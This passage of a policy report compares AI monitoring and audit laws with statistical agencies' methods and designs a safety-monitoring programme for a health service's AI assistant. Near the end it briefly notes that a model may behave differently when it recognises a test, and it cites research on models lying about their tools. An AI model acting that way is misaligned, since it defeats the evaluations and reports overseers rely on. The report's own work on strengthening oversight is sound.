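The laws also focus on disasters. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Harm from an assistant that gave dangerous advice to hundreds of patients in separate conversations might never meet that definition. Developers also have considerable discretion. The law firm Davis Polk notes that California and New York both require large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they set thresholds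 for catastrophic risk.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will go further by requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year to hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as a first in the United States. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees it as a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their procedures work.

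How much the audits show will depend on how auditors interpret the law. Auditors must assess the developer's "internal controls", including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out its safety framework. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "internal controls", so an auditor could confirm that a company has a monitoring team, a budget and a written procedure without checking whether the team's figures are right. Such an audit would resemble the yearly governance review that Brundage and colleagues propose, but without the continuous checks on a model's behaviour that they want alongside it.

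Under the Illinois law, one kind of event does require a new assessment, the deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy such a model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. A server change like the one that made Claude's routing error worse would probably not trigger this requirement.

### Federal agencies and medical devices

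The US government requires its own agencies to monitor some of the AI systems they use. Memo M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to put minimum safeguards in place, including ongoing monitoring that can detect changes in the system, its data or the way people use it. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver.

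The memo calls for periodic human review "where feasible" and lets each agency decide how often to review and what to measure. The 2024 memo it replaced required a review at least once a year and after significant changes. Most agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The inventory lists systems, somewhat like a population register, but does not include how many decisions each system makes.

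The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days. Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to approve planned updates to an AI device in advance, along with the tests each update must pass. Neither rule requires every manufacturer to track how accurate its device is in ordinary use.

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in use, including which measures to use, where the data should come from and what should trigger a reassessment. The request created no new duty. A sepsis model could therefore lose accuracy gradually without any single event that a manufacturer would recognise and report.

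### New York City's hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 has the longest record of any AI audit law described here. It requires employers that screen applicants with automated tools to have an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city has enforced these requirements since July 2023.

Unlike the other laws, it comes with a formula. For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two:

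$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a low ratio can keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

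The city's rules also require employers to publish how many people the ratio leaves out because their data are missing. If another 2,000 applicants had not stated their sex, the ratio would cover only half of the 4,000 people the tool assessed, and the employer would have to report the missing 2,000. But auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. A similar rule at the health service would let an auditor leave out recent immigrants, who account for 1% of conversations.

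Few employers seem to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers may still have complied with the law, since some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided that theirs had too little influence on hiring for the law to cover it. Employers make that judgement themselves, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

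The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, then audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In the audit, published in December 2025, his office called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

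The comptroller's review worked like an audit sample, because a second team checked the first team's judgements. It can't provide a citywide rate of non-compliance, since the 17 cases were only potential violations and the 32 companies are a very small share of the city's employers. But it shows that the department's count was a poor guide to how many employers were breaking the law.

The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a newsletter from the comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. Job applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them, so they had little reason to complain. An enforcement agency that relies on disclosures and complaints will miss the employers that hide their tools best. To find them, it needs another source of names, such as the customer lists of companies that sell hiring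 software.

The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since required a separate study of how such tools affect employees.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who must comply | From when | Main duty | Who defines the measure and the cases |
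|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Formally August 2026, but mostly from December 2027 or August 2028 in practice | Monitoring throughout a system's lifetime | The provider, in its monitoring plan |
| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Already in force, and from January 2027 for ChatGPT | Independent audit at least once a year | The platform supplies the standards and the auditor chooses any sample |
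| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days | The law defines incidents and large developers set their own risk thresholds |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with audits only for large ones | January 2027, and January 2028 for audits | Incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit | The law defines incidents and the developer writes the framework that auditors check |
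| Memo M-25-21 | US federal agencies | April 2025, with a year to comply | Ongoing monitoring and periodic human review | The agency |
| FDA reporting rules | Makers of medical devices | Already in force | Incident reports, usually within 30 days | The FDA defines reportable events |
| Local Law 144 | Employers in New York City that use hiring tools | July 2023 | Independent bias audit every year | The city sets the formula and the employer judges whether its tool is covered |

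The experience of statistical agencies suggests also testing whether a rule requires the operator to state which cases are missing from its figures, keep those figures comparable when definitions change, and check them against an independent sample.

| Rule | Statement of coverage | Continuity when definitions change | Independent sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | No |
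| Digital Services Act | Partly: auditors must explain how a sample represents the service | Partly: auditors receive past measurements | Partly: auditors choose the sample, but need not use one |
| State laws on frontier models | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | No, although Illinois requires an independent auditor |
| Memo M-25-21 | Partly: agencies list their systems | No explicit duty | No |
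| FDA reporting rules | No | No | No |
| Local Law 144 | Partly: employers publish how many people the ratios leave out | Partly: the formula is the same each year | No: the auditor works with data from employers or software companies |

None of the rules explicitly requires a parallel run. An operator could replace its judge model with a more lenient one, report a fall in unsafe advice, and still comply with most of the rules. Under the DSA, auditors might object that the published figure was misleading, if they noticed that the judge had changed.

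### Cost and trade secrets

Companies object that such duties are expensive, and EU lawmakers partly accepted this. The omnibus says that delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies also object to rules that differ from place to place, and the Trump administration wants a single federal law instead of differing state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as similar enough to amount to a national standard. For incident reports, at least, a developer that meets the 72-hour limit will also meet California's 15-day limit.

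The cost depends heavily on what a law requires. A full audit of an AI company takes weeks of interviews and document reviews, which is a good reason to limit it to companies with very large revenues. Checking a single published rate is much cheaper. The health service's monthly audit sample of 2,000 conversations would take clinicians about 1,200 hours a year, less than one full-time job, although the service would also have to pay for secure access and an independent auditor. Even that could be too much for a small company with few users, and Article 72 allows for this by requiring monitoring in proportion to the risk.

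Trade secrets are a harder problem, because an auditor may need to see a model's instructions, security measures and users' conversations. Illinois lets developers redact whatever they consider necessary from the audit report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must publish the redacted report and a summary of the findings. According to DLA Piper, the state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the redacted version. A developer could therefore remove an embarrassing passage, and the officials who enforce the law might not know what it contained.

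The DSA handles this better because it gives auditors access to all the data they need, including personal data, and gives the Commission the complete report. The platform may remove confidential information only from the public version, which protects legitimate secrets without letting the company decide what its regulator can read. Most of the information outsiders need to judge a published rate is not very sensitive. A company can disclose how many conversations it left out, when it changed its definition of unsafe advice and how often the auditor disagreed with its labels without revealing how its model works.

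## How would a monitoring programme based on these lessons work, and where does the comparison fail?

The health service could do more than any of these laws requires. It would have to decide what its figure describes, find out which conversations are missing, measure the rest the same way every month, and let an outsider check the result.

### The programme, step by step

The service first writes down its target population, for example all conversations in which the assistant answers a member of the public, including those through partner apps but not staff tests. It also chooses a unit, and conversations are better than single replies because harm can build up gradually. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes 810 simulated conversations between nine chatbots and users with mental health problems. On average, the chatbots' behaviour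 became more worrying as a conversation went on. Some psychological harms don't show up in any single conversation, according to *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), so the service should also count affected patients, perhaps once a year.

Next, engineers list what the logs leave out. NHS England publishes a monthly statement of this kind for NHS 111, England's phone line for urgent health advice. In its *IUCADC Data Quality Statement March 2025* (2025), suppliers report that a system could not extract the total time of abandoned calls, and that the count of calls assessed by a clinician had risen because of an earlier undercount. The health service could list partner apps that send no logs, hours when logging failed and conversations it had to delete, and estimate the size of each gap. A yearly survey of patients would help with the estimates.

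The service then runs one dated version of the judge model on each day's conversations, with the same scoring guide and surrounding software. Staff will also want to look for new kinds of fault, but they should do this separately, because a procedure that keeps changing is good for finding faults but unsuitable for measuring a trend. For example, the team behind the maternal-health assistant in *MATRI* (2026) reviewed real conversations every week for missed emergencies, calculation errors and other recurring problems. They changed the procedure as they discovered new faults, and did not use it to estimate an overall safety rate.

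Each month, doctors read a random sample of 400 conversations that the judge flagged and 1,600 that it did not. A second doctor independently reads 500 of the 2,000, because clinicians often disagree. Clinicians rating how chatbots handled suicide risk had an agreement score of 0.77 in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Those rating adolescents' conversations in *SAFE-Teen* (2026) scored only 0.55.

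Ambulance services already audit people who give advice by phone. South East Coast Ambulance Service's *Telephone Triage Audit and Practice Development* (2025) sets out monthly checks of three calls for each adviser who performs consistently well, and five or six for each who is new, part-time or struggling. Auditors take part in "levelling" every quarter to keep their scoring consistent, and if an adviser's appeal goes ahead, two other auditors rescore the call. The health service could adopt both practices. Its assistant is easier to measure than a human adviser because all 2,000 of the conversations come from one system, while three calls give little evidence of how often one person makes mistakes.

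Before changing the judge or the scoring guide, the service runs the old and new versions on the same conversations. It should decide in advance what result would justify the change, and be willing to keep the old version. The ONS published criteria for replacing its official population estimates with ones that apply a statistical model to administrative data. The new estimates were only 0.1% lower nationally, according to its update on the project, but the ONS decided not to adopt them after hearing from users and experts.

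Once a year, an independent auditor chooses several months the service has already reported on, draws a fresh sample from them and compares the results with the published figures. The auditor also tests the assistant on questions patients have not asked, such as ones about rare drug combinations. The service publishes a quality report with its figures and a policy for revising them.

### What it would cost, and what to drop first

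The estimate below assumes that a doctor needs three minutes to read a conversation, an engineer spends four hours a week on the judge, the service changes its methods four times a year, and three auditors work for four weeks. The other figures are rough guesses.

| Step | Main problem it addresses | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Define the population and unit | Measuring the wrong thing | 40 |
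| List what the logs omit | Undercoverage | 160 |
| Run a fixed version of the judge | Slow detection of changes | 200 |
| Read the monthly audit sample | The judge's mistakes | 1,500 |
| Run old and new methods in parallel | Definitional drift | 160 |
| Commission the yearly audit | Figures that favour the operator, and faults that users have not yet triggered | 480 |
| Publish the quality report and revisions | Misinterpretation of the figures | 120 |
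| Total | | 2,660 |

That is about 1.7 full-time jobs of 1,600 hours each, plus computing costs. The total depends mostly on how fast doctors read. If they needed 11 minutes per conversation instead of three, the programme would take about 6,700 hours, or four jobs.

If money is short, the service can first save by running the judge on only a random tenth of conversations, which would hardly affect the precision of the monthly figure. If it has to drop a whole step, it should drop the judge, because the audit sample can provide an unbiased rate on its own and the judge's rate is hard to interpret without the audit sample.

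Without the judge, a change between two months would have to be about 0.8 percentage points, rather than about 0.25, to be too large to put down to chance. The service would then depend on complaints, and on fixed test questions after each update, for early warnings. A service more concerned about a rare fatal error than a high average error rate should keep the judge and halve the audit sample instead. The definitions, the list of omissions and the quality report should be cut last, since they take only 320 hours and the other results are hard to interpret without them.

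### Quality reports and revision policies

The ONS's July 2026 quality guide to its population estimates is a good model for the health service's report. It covers who is in the figures, where the data come from, their strengths and limitations, and how uncertain they are. The ONS warns that its new series for 2011 to 2025 is not comparable with the previous one. It also breaks down its revisions. New migration figures lowered the mid-2024 estimate by only 22,000, but this combined 139,000 fewer children with 117,400 more adults.

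Outside pressure helped improve the guide. After its *Compliance Review Mid year population estimates England Wales* (2026), the Office for Statistics Regulation told the ONS that it had to explain the weaknesses of its methods and the uncertainty of its figures more clearly to keep the statistics' quality label.

A revision policy sets out for users when and why published figures may change. The ONS's policy for population and migration statistics distinguishes scheduled revisions, for example to include late data or a better method, from unscheduled corrections of errors. The ONS commits to announcing major changes of method before or alongside the first figures that use them, indicating their likely effect, and recalculating earlier figures where the data allow. It may leave an error uncorrected if the error is smaller than the figure's uncertainty.

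The ONS also has to decide whether to make several changes at once. Users often prefer this because the figures change less often, but it makes the effect of each change harder to identify. For the same reason, the health service should avoid replacing its judge and its scoring guide in the same month. It could label each monthly rate provisional until a third doctor has settled the disputed cases, and publish the final rate on a fixed date.

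AI developers publish much less than statistical offices do about the quality of their monitoring figures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that six clearly described monitoring their models' outputs. The other five were vague about it, though they may do more than they publish.

Anthropic publishes figures on banned accounts every six months. The series began in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and continues in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026):

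| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026. Anthropic does not explain the rise alongside the figures or give the total number of accounts, so readers can't tell whether misuse increased, detection improved or the company had more users. Its description of what the figures count has also changed. In August 2025 Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy, but by January 2026 it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. This may be a new definition or a fuller description of the old one.

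About 11% of appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded in the latest period, up from about 3% in the previous one. Most banned users never appeal, so this rate does not measure the share of all bans that were wrong. Anthropic could estimate that share by having staff who did not make the original decisions review a random sample of bans.

In 2026, Anthropic switched its figures on child sexual abuse material from counting pieces of content to counting reports, so the totals before and after are not directly comparable. But it now separately lists the 2,018 reports that came from a classifier for previously unknown material, which lets readers see how much that method contributed.

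Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes selected cases of misuse, which can alert other companies but can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) comes with templates that EU rules prescribe, which may make some figures easier to compare.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Populations usually change slowly, whereas one update can alter the assistant's answers in an afternoon. The service can still correct a frequent measurement with a better, less frequent one, but it has to organise its checks by version as well as by date. If it updated the assistant every week, each version would have only about 500 of the 2,000 conversations in the monthly sample, and the standard error for a single version would be twice as large as for the whole sample. The service can also test a new version on stored questions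 before releasing it, an advantage over statisticians, who cannot try out next year's population in advance.

Rare disasters are a more serious problem, because agencies mainly estimate totals and averages. Suppose the assistant makes a fatal error once in 100,000 conversations, or about 120 times a year. Even if doctors read 24,000 random conversations a year, they would have a 79% chance of finding none of these errors. It would help if doctors checked every flag for potentially fatal advice, but they would still miss errors that the judge doesn't flag, and the checks would take about 2,460 hours a year, nearly doubling the staff time. The statistical approach fails for the worst cases, so the service has to rely on designed tests and investigations of individual incidents.

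Unlike a statistical agency, which describes a population, an operator tries to change what it measures. This is harmless if the service fixes a fault and then draws a fresh random sample, but it is a problem if the service uses the same judge to block unsafe replies and to measure how many remain. The judge would find almost nothing wrong with the replies that reached patients, because it would already have blocked everything it could detect. With the judge from the earlier audit example, about 1,000 unsafe conversations a month would still get through. The researchers who simulated mental health conversations suggest a filter of this kind, which would detect rising risk and edit replies before users saw them. Filters can protect patients, but the lesson about audit samples holds only if doctors measure what the filter misses.

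Access to data also differs. Statistical agencies often have a legal right to records, while an AI auditor may see only what the company agrees to show. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so that readers know how far to trust an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

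Public conversations can only partly substitute for a company's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used public conversations to predict how often OpenAI's models would misbehave. Their prediction errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for other kinds.

A customer may be able to secure better access through a contract. NHS Pathways is the software that guides 111 and 999 call handlers. Its licence requires providers' systems to send assessment data in real time for quality monitoring, according to *Urgent and Emergency Care Continuous Quality Improvement API*. The health service could demand similar terms from its partner apps and from the model's developer. The agencies' methods can work for AI only where a law or contract provides the data.

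People do not usually behave differently because a census is under way, but a model may do so if it recognises a test. This makes the designed tests in the yearly audit less reliable. The problem affects the monthly sample much less, because the assistant has answered before anyone selects the conversation. The census lesson therefore applies to everyday use, which is a strong reason to keep sampling real conversations, but it does not apply to tests of questions that no patient has asked.

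### Is safety engineering a better model?

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Harleen Kaur Sidhu, Rebecca Scholefield and their colleagues look to high-risk industries instead of statistical agencies. They want monitoring to detect incidents and preserve the evidence needed to explain them, and they point to near-miss reporting and aviation's methods of forecasting accidents. The strongest reason to follow these industries is that they aim to prevent the next accident. If the assistant recommends a lethal dose even once, engineers should look for the cause immediately, whatever the overall rate of unsafe advice.

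Medicine has similar programmes. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) compares the monitoring of health AI, which aims to stop severe failures before they spread, to hospitals' continuing review of clinicians and routine quality control of imaging equipment. Drug-safety regulators also act on what they find. According to *From Theory to Practice* (2025), they collect and assess information about medicines, decide what to do, tell the people affected, and monitor the consequences.

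These fields are a better guide to rare, severe harm and how to respond to it. But incident reports alone cannot show how common a problem is. If pharmacists report 10 near misses in March and 20 in June, the assistant may have become more dangerous, or more pharmacists may have learned how to report. An audit sample can help distinguish between these explanations if the fault is common enough to appear in it.

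The service can use both approaches. When a pharmacist reports a dangerous drug combination, engineers can trace the cause and add the question to the assistant's tests, while doctors search the log for other patients who received the same advice. Later audit samples would show whether the assistant's advice on medicines had become safer overall, but that combination might be too rare to appear in them.
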